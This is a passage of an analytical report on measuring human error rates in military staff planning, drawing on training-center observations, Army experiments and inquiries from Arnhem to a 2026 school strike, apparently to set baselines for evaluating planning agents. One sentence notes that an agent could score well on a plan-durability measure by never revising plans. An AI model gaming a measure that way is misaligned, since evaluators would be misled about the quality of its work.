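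Sustainment (supply, maintenance, medical care and the like) is the most familiar example of a neglected function. According to the 2024 report, planners concentrate on maneuver and fires and assume that the logisticians and the officers responsible for protecting the force will fit what they have to the finished plan. Units often assign a single field-grade logistics officer to the planning section of a corps or division, which the 2023 observers consider usually not enough. In the river crossing, that officer would be the only one able to warn the planners that the fuel for 360 vehicles has to cross on the same rafts.

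Some staff products are defective because they are out of date. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* quotes an observer who found that working groups met at times that left their results out of date, so decision meetings often had inaccurate information. The paper opens with a hypothetical division that has lost half its bridging equipment during a river crossing, with three hours until the next meeting to develop courses of action and 14 hours until the next fragmentary order. That order could contain no mistakes and still be useless when it arrives, and a reviewer who checked only its text would pass it. In the 1991 division exercise, only 20 percent of the division's orders went out early enough for units to carry them out in full, so lateness should probably count as a defect, with the deadline fixed beforehand.

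Reports from other training centers resemble these. Fuller (2025), in *Winning with Sustainment*, summarized the records of brigade support battalions, which supply brigades, at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center in Germany from 2022 to 2024. Their staffs followed the MDMP inconsistently and often issued orders late. When the logistics planners bypassed the operations section, companies received orders that conflicted with earlier ones. Fuller calls these the most common themes, which implies that somebody compared their frequencies, but he gives none. An account on the website of CIMSEC, a naval and security think tank, describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center whose "two-minute" update took 45 minutes and showed that his staff's picture of the battle was badly wrong. The account says this happens there "nearly every month", which is a rough frequency, but it doesn't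 say how many brigades avoided the problem.

None of the leading observations in the 2023 and 2024 reports includes a rate; the observers write "often", "usually" and "frequently". For fiscal 2025, Mower and colleagues provide an opening chapter on experimentation, a chapter of overall observations, and a chapter for each of six fields, such as intelligence and fires. Their foreword describes this material as observations and learning and mentions no counts.

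Recent reports describe staffs neglecting branch plans, much as staffs neglected contingency plans in 1992, but they can't show whether about half or three quarters of staffs still do. Suppose the share of staffs with no plans for future operations had fallen from 73 percent to 20. An observer who saw the fault in one exercise out of five would still have good reason to report it as a lesson, and might well call it common. The recent reports do list faults that experienced officers think worth looking for, and an evaluator can turn that list into a marking key for orders written by staffs and by agents.

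### Why observers find so much wrong

Observers write to teach and have little reason to count sound orders. The Center for Army Lessons Learned says its purpose is to drive change in the Army, and it describes Warfighter exercises as "leader development experiences" on its page for the 2024 report. Some of the observations were also selected because they showed problems. One set behind Fallesen's review began with an analyst searching three years of records for systemic problems in command and control, from which researchers then picked 33 lessons. Such a search misses exercises in which nothing went wrong. If the 1992 analysts similarly printed the items on which units had done worst, their percentages overstate how badly staffs do overall, even if each one is correct.

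Coaching, by contrast, may lower the defect rate. An observer who asks a planner whether the riverbanks can really take 30 vehicles an hour has probably removed a defect from the order. Staffs at war have no such observer, so a defect rate from a coached exercise could be too low. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

The scoring standard can make a bigger difference than either, and a standard that nearly every unit fails can't be used to tell weak units from strong ones. Observers at the Joint Readiness Training Center, another of the Army's combat training centers, used to rate each unit against long checklists, marking every subtask GO or NOGO and every task as trained, needing improvement or untrained. Fober (1997), in *The Utility of the Training and Evaluation Outline Data Base*, examined the results for the Army Research Institute. Observers had rated most tasks untrained, so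 the only advice a unit could take from its ratings was to train everything. Foo (2019), in *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)*, puts the share at more than 70 percent of company tasks, across five visiting units.

The center then switched to a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent". The middle grade, "adequate", meant that the unit could perform the task to standard. Over nine rotations (a rotation is one visit by a training unit), observers gave 84,866 "adequate" ratings for subtasks, more than half of the total, and they graded many others higher. On the earlier scale they had failed most subtasks. The units may have improved between the two periods, but the change of scale probably explains more of the difference. Some subtasks had as many as 20 standards. If a unit had to meet all 20 for a GO and met each one 97 percent of the time, it would still fail about 46 percent of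 the time.

The 64 percent figure is hard to trust because the analysts rated plans only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and did not record how bad a plan had to be to fail. A hopeless plan and a plan with one serious gap would count the same.

The new scale also had faults. Observers bunched their ratings so tightly that the averages for the 13 most frequently rated company tasks ran only from 2.3 to 2.9. Fober found statistically significant differences among the tasks but doubted that anyone would want to plan training around them. One platoon position had average ratings between 4.4 and 4.9 for five consecutive rotations, while the other 17 averaged between 1.2 and 3.7. A different unit filled that position each time, but the observer normally stayed with it, so the high ratings almost certainly reflect the observer, though Fober could not be sure because the records did not show when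 observers changed.

Observers had reasons to be careless with the checklists. Many filled them in long after the event, and several former observers told Fober that the data went into a "black hole". The center stopped collecting the ratings soon afterwards. Pass or fail (GO/NOGO) remained the Army's standard method, and the 106 officers and sergeants Foo surveyed clearly preferred it to a numerical scale for the smaller steps of a task. Fober suggested rating fewer, broader things. He had 17 infantry instructors sort 21 subtasks of preparing for combat, many of them planning steps, into six categories, and a majority agreed on where each one belonged. He didn't test whether they would also agree on how well a given platoon had done.

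The lenient platoon observer is the most worrying detail for anyone using observers' judgments as a human baseline. If one person's habits can move an average by two points on a five-point scale, an agent and a staff marked by different observers could differ by that much even if their work were equally good. The same people should therefore mark both the agent and the staff.

Training centers also keep a strong, dedicated opposing force, and many staffs lose to it. In the 1991 division exercise, the staff most often changed plan elements because the enemy was stronger than expected. A strong opponent inflates any error measure that depends on how the battle went, including the share of wrong predictions. It does not explain a missing boundary or a technically incorrect order, which would be just as wrong against a weak enemy.

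Finally, many of the staffs are new to working together, or to working in the form the exercise requires. According to the 2023 report, divisions and corps do not man their rear command post at home, so it has had no chance to practice alongside the main one. The U.S. Army's *The WFX Dilemma* describes Reserve and National Guard units that ran into avoidable trouble in Warfighter exercises because nobody had told them basic things such as where they would operate. But in the 1991 exercise, a division staff that observers judged to be experienced still had trouble analyzing courses of action as a team. Whether new staffs bias the baseline depends on which staff the agent would replace.

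### Checks from RAND

RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the Army, studied units at the National Training Center in the 1990s. Its analysts were not there to coach, so their findings are a partial check on the observers' tendency to dwell on faults. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, concluded, as the observers did, that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans, managing preparation and influencing the battle once it began.

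*Company Performance at the National Training Center* (Hallmark and Crowley, 1997) gives a more favorable picture of planning. It found that companies could do basic planning adequately but not complex planning, and that they planned better than they executed. Companies have almost no staff, and the commander plans with a few subordinates, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a division. But the split between basic and complex planning is useful because a single failure rate for "plans" averages over easy and hard problems. An agent tested mainly on easy problems would look better than human planners whose record includes hard ones.

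If units execute worse than they plan, judging a plan by the battle's outcome also blames planners for other people's mistakes. The Joint Readiness Training Center's ratings are weak further evidence that units do execute worse than they plan. Companies averaged 2.6 for developing and communicating a plan, 2.5 for the assault and 2.3 for the defense, but the ratings were so bunched and biased that gaps of this size prove nothing by themselves.

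Exercise data can also reveal causes that observers may miss. *Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith, Hodges and Burn, 1990) checked the accuracy of simulated artillery fire and found that only about a third of missions did damage or suppressed the enemy. The initial fire plans were not accurate enough. This result measures something different from the 1992 finding that 70 percent of fire support plans failed to support the maneuver. The paper partly attributes the poor results to equipment, because an observer with a map, a compass and binoculars can't reliably hit a target with the first rounds. Some of the misses would therefore have happened even if the staff had planned perfectly.

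In a later RAND briefing, Grossman (1995) argued that experiments at the center could yield important qualitative insights into a new doctrine or piece of equipment, but that the limits of the database and the statistical problems of a single rotation made the numbers less useful. Testing an agent in one exercise would raise the same problem, since the result could easily be due to the particular staff, enemy commander or terrain.

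### The case for training centers

People who run these exercises could accept all of this and still reasonably argue that nothing else in peacetime comes as close to war. In a Warfighter exercise, unlike in a laboratory, the situation changes while the staff plans. The enemy attacks, reports arrive late or contradict each other, and the staff has to deal with the consequences of what it wrote the day before. Estimates and orders rarely become outdated unless time is passing and an opponent is trying to win. According to the account of the brigade commander's 45-minute update, most brigades arrive well prepared for the first day of the fight, but their staffs lose track afterwards. A test that asks a rested staff for one order would measure only first-day performance.

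An agent that writes a sound order from a tidy packet of documents may also do much worse after several days of contradictory reports and changes to its own earlier orders. A fair comparison with a tired staff would need to test the agent under those conditions.

All this is a strong reason to measure staffs at training centers. It does not make the 1992 percentages more usable, because their main problem is that nobody recorded what was counted or out of how many. Future reports could avoid this with a log kept by the observers, who already read the orders. They would have to record every order a staff issues, including those in which they find nothing wrong, along with its deadline and the time it went out. A second observer would have to mark a sample of the orders without seeing the first one's marks. A division that issues one fragmentary order a day produces ten in a ten-day exercise,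 so four exercises a year with one division in each would yield about 40. Those 40 would come from only four staffs, so a single poor staff would account for a quarter of them.

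## Using controlled studies of staff accuracy

Researchers can get a denominator for an error rate faster than at the training centers by giving officers a set problem and marking the answers. Researchers working for the US Army did this from the 1970s to the early 1990s, usually testing one part of staff work at a time, such as choosing between options or passing on information. Few of them marked a finished plan. Many readers will find the results through Fallesen's 1993 review, which contains several copying errors and reverses one finding, so the original reports are worth checking.

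### Choosing between two courses of action

*The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992) describes the most detailed of these experiments. Twenty-eight officers, all but one of them majors or above, worked in pairs as planners for a division attacking across the Fulda River in Germany. The division commander had already narrowed the choice to a main attack in the north or the south. Each pair had a little over four hours to choose one and justify it in writing.

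The researchers designed the problem so that attacking in the north looked better at first glance, because more enemy troops were in the south. A careful planner would notice that the northern attack had to cross the Fulda at night, where the river was too deep to ford, there were few bridges, and the enemy was dug in on the far bank. In the south, the division could ford the river, and the enemy's reserve would have to leave its positions to fight, exposing itself to air attack. Specialists from the staff college had solved the problem beforehand and chosen the south. Fallesen and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced an equally good solution.

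Four pairs worked however they liked, five followed nine prescribed steps on worksheets, and five followed the same steps on a computer that stored the data and did the arithmetic.

| Measure | No set procedure (4 pairs) | Worksheets (5 pairs) | Computer (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that chose the experts' option | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average points for the justification, out of 7 | 1.25 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
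| Share of the experts' critical events identified | 36% (one pair) | 75% | 69% (four pairs) |
| Combat power missing from the main attack, compared with the experts' plan | 34% (one pair) | 26% | 45% (four pairs) |
| Pairs that made arithmetic errors in the wargame | Did not do the sums | 4 | 0 |

Ten of the 14 pairs (71 percent) chose the better of the two options. Pairs guessing at random would get at least 10 right about 9 percent of the time, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 42 to 92 percent. Eight of the 10 guided pairs were right, compared with two of the four unguided pairs, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

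The choice alone is a weak measure because a pair can be right for a poor reason. The researchers therefore scored the justifications as well, with up to four points for recognizing the dug-in enemy and up to three for recognizing the difficult crossing. One unguided pair chose the south because it would be faster, and its justification scored zero because it mentioned neither the river nor the troops dug in behind it. An evaluator who tests an agent on a choice between two options should also score its justification, since an agent that guesses will be right half the time.

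The guided pairs did better on the justifications than the unguided pairs, by more than chance would easily explain. But they also had help that the others lacked. After they had listed the relevant facts, the moderator gave them the experts' list, and before the wargame he gave them the experts' force layout and critical events. The experts' facts included the limits on bridging, so the guided pairs had already seen in writing some of the points on which the researchers later marked them. Fallesen and colleagues concede that the standard lists may have "leveled" performance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the prescribed procedure than it first appears. The guided pairs also made their eight correct choices out of ten just after someone had corrected their earlier mistakes, which rarely happens to a real staff.

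### Facts that planners missed

The pairs missed 78 percent of the 24 facts that the experts thought relevant. The researchers gave credit only for facts on the experts' list, so a pair got none for writing down a different fact, however useful. No fact appeared on every pair's list, and five of the experts' facts were not mentioned by any pair. The researchers judged that some of the missing facts, such as the standard loads of ammunition and fuel, were important but not necessarily critical to the plan.

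Older experiments also suggest that not every missing fact should be treated as an error. In 1973 Krumm and colleagues had 20 senior officers write a plan for a division defending against two enemy divisions, and marked the plans against staff college solutions. According to Fallesen, the best scorers had gathered 80 to 90 significant facts, and officers with far fewer or far more did worse. Michel and Riedel compared eight staff college instructors with eight students and found that the instructors used less, and less detailed, information but produced equally good tactical concepts. Scoring by the number of facts would have given the instructors lower marks. It would also overrate an agent, which can copy every fact from its input without using any of them.

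Some of the 1992 pairs seem to have had more trouble using the facts than learning them. After the exercise, every officer took a test that included a question on where the division could most easily ford the Fulda. In three of the four pairs that chose the northern route, both officers answered correctly, but only one of those three pairs mentioned in its justification that the river could not be forded on that route. A reviewer would count the other two pairs' omission as a defect in their written recommendations, whatever the officers knew.

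That test had 32 multiple-choice questions, and the average score was 54 percent, with individual scores ranging from 28 to 81. The main text of Fallesen's review gives the average as 34 percent, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because he writes in the same sentence that the officers failed to recall "almost half" of what was important, and his appendix gives 54. Even the correct average is a poor measure of how much of the situation a planner grasps, because the researchers made the test hard on purpose to separate strong officers from weak ones. Fewer than a quarter of the officers knew how many times the division would cross an autobahn on the way to its objective. The scores also did not correlate significantly with the quality of the justifications.

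The calculations are easier to judge, since anyone can check them. Four of the five worksheet pairs made mistakes when adding or multiplying their wargame estimates. One pair added the duration of the supporting attack to that of the main attack, although the two would happen at the same time, and got 62 hours instead of 57. (Fallesen and colleagues write in their summary that all five pairs made mistakes, but in their detailed account one pair made none.) None of the mistakes changed a pair's choice. The researchers did not record how many calculations each pair did, so the error rate is known only per pair, not per calculation.

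The review contains another error that matters to evaluators choosing strong officers to compare with an agent. Fifteen of the officers had taken short computerized ability tests, and Fallesen writes that those who scored higher on two of the tests wrote better justifications. In the original report, lower scores on those tests went with better justifications. Fallesen and colleagues had not expected this and thought it might be chance.

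### Passing information to colleagues

The pairs in the Fulda experiment sat at one table with all the information. On a real staff, an officer may write a faulty paragraph because a colleague knew something and didn't pass it on. Kaplan (1980), in *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, measured how often information got through in 13 battalion command groups training on a simulator. Before planning began, instructors playing the officers' counterparts at brigade briefed them separately, except for the commander and the operations officer, who were briefed together. Each briefing contained facts that nobody else received. For instance, the logistics officer learned that the speed limit on the open highway was 40 miles an hour, which the commander, the personnel officer and the company commanders also needed to know.

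The group then planned for three to four hours and briefed its company commanders. About two hours later, the officers answered 35 multiple-choice questions on the facts from the briefings. The instructions told them to answer "unknown" instead of guessing.

Officers recalled 81 percent of what their own briefers had told them and 63 percent of what they needed from colleagues. Kaplan calculated the second figure only over facts the colleague still remembered, so multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often a needed fact from the brigade briefing reached a second officer, which is about half the time (0.81 × 0.63 ≈ 0.51). Fallesen describes the 81 percent as what the battalion "as a whole" remembered, which makes the loss look like 19 percent.

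The rate ranged from 80 percent for the best combination of sender and receiver to 17 percent for the worst, and the six worst fell between 17 and 37 percent. Fallesen gives the 17 percent figure in the summary of his review, so people are likely to quote it, but it describes only the worst pair in an average staff. Personnel officers usually scored lowest at both sending and receiving. Commanders and operations officers did fairly well at both, although the commanders who passed on the most information generally received the least from their staffs. The intelligence officer alone held 15 of the 35 facts, and the commander needed 11 of those, so an intelligence officer who shared little could lower the whole group's score.

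Kaplan tested memory hours after the planning had finished. An officer may have used the speed limit correctly in the march timetable and then forgotten it, or written it in a notebook he couldn't open during the test. Another may have remembered it but ignored it when planning. An evaluator who adapts the method should look for each fact in the order itself and check, for example, that no convoy has to exceed 40 miles an hour to arrive on time. The same check works for an agent, or for several agents that pass work to each other.

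The result also depends on how much the group has practiced together. In *Improvement in Command Group Performance as a Result of Diagnostic Feedback*, Thomas, Barber and Kaplan used an information-flow questionnaire to compare five battalion groups on the first and last of four one-day exercises. They credited the training and the feedback for the groups' improvement, so a baseline measured on a staff's first day probably understates the performance of a staff that has worked together for a while.

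### Telling the commander what the facts mean

A briefer can give the commander every fact but no conclusion. In 1985 Metlay and colleagues coded videotapes of five battalion command groups, each on the first and last day of an exercise. According to Fallesen, nearly all of the 76 briefers presented facts, but 33 (43 percent) drew any inference from them and 6 (8 percent) stated a conclusion.

Fallesen's account is inconsistent here too. He gives the share who drew inferences as 43 percent in one chapter and 41 percent in another. More seriously, he calls the occasions situation briefings in the text but operation order briefings in the appendix. The difference matters because an officer reporting ammunition stocks to the commander ought to say whether they will run out, while an officer reading an order to company commanders has less need to, since the order already contains the conclusions.

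The 8 percent figure therefore can't serve as an error rate, because it measures how often briefers stated a conclusion aloud without accounting for how many briefings needed one. The 76 briefers also came from only five groups, whose habits may have been unusual. Fallesen argues that nearly every briefer should offer inferences and conclusions, which seems too strict for a routine report in which nothing has changed.

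Some omissions are plainly errors. An observer at one large exercise heard a briefer tell the commander that a corps would run out of tank ammunition in a day and a half, then move on to the next point. The commander stopped him and asked which units would run out, where they were, and whether he could take ammunition from somebody else, but nobody could answer.

Giving several briefers the same information avoids the missing denominator problem. Gieselman and Samet gave 16 officers a tactical scenario and 30 messages about an enemy attack and asked for a summary, and five military analysts rated each summary good or poor. Officers whose summaries were rated good explained which enemy units the moving troops would reinforce, while those whose summaries were rated poor only noted how close the troops were to the border. A marking key for briefings could include whether the writer names the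 likely main thrust, locates the enemy's follow-on forces, and says what is still unknown.

### Forecasts and first guesses

In the Fulda experiment, the worksheet pairs expected the division to lose an average of 130 to 147 major items of equipment, depending on the option, and the computer pairs expected 104 to 134. The experts expected 327 to 341. Nobody fought the battle, so the experts' figure is also a forecast, and the gap doesn't prove that the officers underestimated losses. The officers rated their confidence at 2 on a scale of 5, on average, and their estimates varied widely from pair to pair, even though they were trained and had the same information. Fallesen and colleagues partly blame the Army, which had no adequate data or method for making such estimates.

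Hamm gave 294 students at the Army's staff college and 154 undergraduates a written account of a mission, such as an attack across a river, and asked how likely it was to succeed. Some read that the enemy was at 50 percent strength, others that it was at 70 or 90. According to Fallesen, the estimates did not respond to the difference. Each person saw only one version, so no one could compare enemy strengths, and they read a page of text rather than working on a planning problem. Still, a forecast should change when the enemy is nearly twice as strong, so the error can be identified without knowing the true odds. An evaluator could run this test on an agent by changing only the enemy's strength in the intelligence report.

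In a study by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 21 intelligence soldiers grew more confident in their first prediction as reports came in. The researchers had balanced each update, with three reports pointing to a northern approach, three to a southern one and nine favoring neither, so it should have left the soldiers about as sure as before. The more experienced analysts also predicted events that would confirm their view. When those events didn't happen, they first came up with further expectations and only later lost confidence.

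The study measured how the soldiers treated evidence, not how often they were wrong. A soldier whose first guess was correct would show the same pattern, so the study gives no error rate. Some evidence also suggests that the habit is weaker when planners judge their own options. In each of the ten guided pairs at the Fulda, at least one officer had settled on an option before the step where they were meant to compare the options. Five of the pairs included an officer who later changed his mind, and four of those five ended with the better option.

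### How long plans last

The Army Research Institute also developed the Army Command and Control Evaluation System, which scores a whole headquarters during an exercise. Its designers reasoned that a good plan is one the staff doesn't have to change. They ranked plans that run as written highest, followed by plans that need small adjustments, plans that fall back on a contingency written in advance, and plans the staff has to scrap. Observers record whether each element of the plan stays in force for as long as the staff intended, and the researchers used these records to calculate the 72 percent average for six divisions.

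Castro, Hicks and colleagues (1992), in *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991*, report how the method worked during a five-day division exercise. Few whole plans lasted as intended, and half lasted 4.2 hours or less. Most orders went out too late for units to carry them out in full.

The staff was not responsible for all of this. The division went onto the defensive twice, the second time because the exercise director had decided that it had met its training objectives for the attack. The review's shorter account might wrongly suggest that the enemy forced both changes. The orders were late partly because the status reports the staff relied on were late or incomplete. The headline figures also leave out some things the division did well. The observers saw no conflicting information from its command posts, and its orders were generally clear, so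 subordinate units spent little time asking what they meant.

Durability rewards some bad behavior. A staff that learns the enemy has moved artillery behind its crossing site keeps its plan elements in force if it sticks to the site, but loses points if it moves the crossing. A vague plan also lasts longer than a precise one because there is less in it to change. An agent could score very well by never revising anything. The measure is more useful alongside a count of defects, when a reviewer who sees a low score checks whether the staff changed its plan because of new information or because of something it should have noticed at the start.

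The data were also thin. Castro and colleagues had 14 observers for 256 measures. Some observers were inexperienced, the forms were new, and observers could not interrupt the training to ask questions, so they did not collect enough data to address every measure properly. Castro and colleagues also warn that their conclusions rest on a sample of what the headquarters did. The method was meant for brigades and corps too, but Ross, Layton and Hayes (1995), in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System Documentation*, write that the Army had rarely used it outside division exercises. A brigade evaluator would therefore have little to compare a new score with.

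### Allowing for the age of the results

The officers in these studies worked with paper maps and notebooks, or with computers that most of them had never used. The computer pairs at the Fulda give a small hint of what better tools would change. After about two hours of training, they made no arithmetic errors, but they did no better than the worksheet pairs at listing facts, identifying critical events or justifying a choice. A present-day staff with spreadsheets should rarely make arithmetic errors, so the table's figure of four pairs out of five is a poor baseline for an agent today. Shared digital records should also have reduced the losses that Kaplan measured, although only for officers who look in them. There is less reason to expect improvement in forecasting losses or in giving up a first guess, since those failures came from judgment rather than poor access to information.

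The table below lists the main results. Each sample is so small or artificial that an evaluator should use its figure to design a test, not to set a pass mark.

| Task | Measure | Result | Sample | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two courses of action | Pairs that chose the experts' option | 10 of 14 (71%) | 14 pairs of officers | Fallesen and colleagues |
| Gather facts | Share of the experts' 24 facts identified | 22% | 14 pairs | Fallesen and colleagues |
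| Understand the situation | Average score on a 32-question test | 54% (range 28 to 81) | 28 officers | Fallesen and colleagues |
| Add up wargame estimates by hand | Pairs with at least one arithmetic error | 4 of 5 | 5 pairs | Fallesen and colleagues |
| Remember one's own briefing | Facts recalled | 81% | 13 battalion groups | Kaplan |
| Get information from colleagues | Facts recalled, if the colleague still knew them | 63% (17 to 80 by sender and receiver) | 13 battalion groups | Kaplan |
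| Brief on the situation or order | Briefers who stated a conclusion | 6 of 76 (8%) | 5 battalion groups on two days each | Metlay and colleagues |
| Estimate the chance of success | Change in the estimate with enemy strength | None found | 294 officers, 154 undergraduates | Hamm |
| Predict the enemy's approach | Confidence as balanced reports arrived | Tended to rise | 21 soldiers | Tolcott and colleagues |
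| Write plans that last | Plan elements in force for the intended time | 72% on average (range 40 to 98) | 6 divisions | Fallesen, from several exercises |
| Write plans that last | Plan elements in force for the intended time | 19 of 32 (59%) | 1 division | Castro and colleagues |
| Issue orders on time | Orders early enough to carry out in full | 20% | 1 division | Castro and colleagues |

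## Learning from historical planning failures

The experiments test one part of staff work and are scored within hours, so they can't show how a mistake gets past several people whose job is to find it, or how much harm it does afterwards. Inquiries into failed operations can, because investigators start from the damage and work back to the first wrong step. The four cases here run from 1944 to 2026. Two concern choosing targets for air strikes, which is different work from writing a brigade's orders, but in both jobs planners take a fact from a record, build on it and pass the result to reviewers.

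### Arnhem, 1944

In September 1944, in Operation Market Garden, the Allies dropped three airborne divisions along a road through the Netherlands. The paratroops were to seize the bridges and hold them while British tanks drove about 64 miles to the last one, over the Rhine at Arnhem. Charles MacDonald describes the operation in *The Siegfried Line Campaign* (1963), a volume of the US Army's official history. Of roughly 10,000 men who fought north of the river at Arnhem, fewer than 2,500 got back across it.

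Historians still argue about where the Arnhem plan first went wrong. The air plan is the best candidate under this report's definition of an error, because other officers could see its problems at the time. The air commanders allowed one lift a day and wanted to avoid anti-aircraft guns reported near the bridge, and planners thought the ground beside it too soft for gliders. The British 1st Airborne Division would therefore arrive over several days, on fields six to eight miles from the bridge.

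Each of these reasons was defensible, but together they meant that about half of the troops who landed on the first day had to stay and guard the fields for the next lift. That left one brigade to walk to the bridge after the Germans had seen the parachutes. About 700 men reached the northern end and held it for more than three days, but the tanks did not get through.

Three things might have corrected the plan:

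- **Other commanders.** James Gavin, who commanded the American 82nd Airborne Division, recalled being astonished when he heard how far from the bridge the British meant to land. He said nothing to them, because he assumed that they knew their business.
- **Intelligence.** Decoded German messages and the Dutch resistance pointed to two SS armored divisions refitting near Arnhem. Eisenhower's chief of staff flew to see Montgomery, whose plan it was, and Montgomery brushed the warning aside.
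- **Time.** The staffs had seven days from approval to takeoff, and most of the firm warnings arrived after they had settled the landing fields. A warning that would have been cheap to act on at the start would now have meant redoing the whole air plan.

Operation Market Garden failed to get an army over the Rhine, which was its purpose, though Montgomery later called it 90 percent successful. His figure isn't absurd if he was counting bridges or miles of road, since the Allies took nearly every crossing except the last. In the 1991 division exercise, too, most plan elements lasted as intended but few whole plans did.

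### Eight helicopters, 1980

On April 24, 1980, eight US Navy helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. They were to fly by night to a landing strip in the Iranian desert, refuel, and carry the assault force to a hiding place near the city. The mission needed six working helicopters at the strip. One crew abandoned its aircraft in the desert after a warning light signaled a possible crack in a rotor blade. Another turned back when its instruments failed in a dust cloud. A third helicopter arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. With five left, the commanders called off the rescue. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

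The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a panel led by retired admiral James Holloway to review the mission. In its August 1980 report, the panel wrote that a planner free of other constraints would probably have asked for at least ten helicopters. It also found that the carrier could have taken more.

A small calculation shows how much two more aircraft matter. Suppose each helicopter has a 0.8 chance of reaching the strip in working order, and that they fail independently. (The 0.8 is an assumption, not a figure from the panel.) The chance of having at least six out of n is

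P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k), summed from k = 6 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k aircraft from n. For eight aircraft, the chance of exactly six is 29.4 percent, of exactly seven 33.6 percent, and of all eight 16.8 percent, or about 80 percent in total. The last column of the table repeats the sum for a night on which dust cuts every aircraft's chance to 0.6.

| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six, at 0.8 each | Chance of at least six, at 0.6 each |
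|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 5% |
| 8 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 97% | 63% |
| 12 | more than 99% | 84% |

With eight aircraft, each 80% reliable, an average of 6.4 would be working. The mission needed six, so a planner who considered only the average would have accepted eight despite a one-in-five chance of failure. Spares protect less against dust than against ordinary breakdowns because dust affects every aircraft at once.

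An outside reviewer might have done this calculation, but the planners were so anxious about secrecy that no independent group tested the plan before it reached the Joint Chiefs. The Holloway panel thought the chiefs had in effect reviewed their own work. The whole force never rehearsed together from start to finish. The plan's weather annex covered suspended dust, but secrecy kept the helicopter crews from learning about it. The panel reported that the pilot who turned back would have carried on if someone had told him the air was clear at the landing strip.

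The panel nonetheless judged the operation feasible and the decision to attempt it justified. An evaluator should mark the small number of helicopters as a defect, but doing so doesn't imply that the commanders should not have attempted the operation.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew hit the building they were ordered to hit, but the CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred meters away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July.

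The chain began when a CIA officer tried to locate the arms agency from its street address. None of his maps showed the building, so he estimated its position from the numbering on parallel streets. Soldiers use this technique to find roughly where they are, but Tenet told the committee that it was not a proper way to locate a bombing target.

The review process could still have caught this. Before a strike, officers compare the target with databases of embassies, hospitals and other places not to bomb. China had moved its embassy across the river in 1996, but the databases still listed it at the old site. American diplomats had been to the new building, but nobody had entered the new address. Satellite pictures showed nothing to mark it as an embassy. Reviewers at higher headquarters later compared the target's coordinates with the data that had come with them and found that the two agreed,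 a check that Tenet called a "circular process".

One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one. He telephoned colleagues and eventually the headquarters in Italy that was handling the strikes, but nobody stopped the attack. China's government has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not published its investigation. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. The account below therefore relies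 on leaks, senators' letters and a UN inquiry, and a final report could change it.

There is no official American count, so the best casualty figure is the Minab prosecutor's final one of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Higher figures from early reporting still circulate. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports an Iranian state media toll of 168, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175.

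The first error was an outdated database entry. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* reports that in 2016 a barrier was built between the school and the compound, and the school got its own entrance. Ten years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still did not reflect the change when US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the data to produce the target coordinates.

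Several people and systems had noticed the problem. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019. The concern was "not heeded", in Kaine's words, and reviewers kept revalidating the school as a military target. It is not publicly known whether the people who could have changed the list ever saw the analyst's note. Kaine first asks Hegseth what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such a concern.

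The reports of warnings closer to the strike come from three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the software used to develop targets displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials disregarded the alerts for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never got into the database. The analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

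The Pentagon also had fewer people working to prevent such strikes. Soon after taking over the department, Hegseth scaled back the office Congress had created for this purpose, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). We can't tell from public information whether the missing staff would have re-examined this entry.

Many people at first blamed AI for the school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the opposite view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that analysts had built over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the new wall in satellite images and had missed, or failed to record,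 public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible but untested. Much of the account describes how such targets normally get onto the list, and the sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a closer computer analysis of the images.

According to Crust News, however, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished Pentagon report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, since people may have let the entry go stale and then trusted software that drew on it. Until the report comes out, nobody outside the government can tell what the AI did, so an evaluator should not count Minab as a purely human error or as an AI error.

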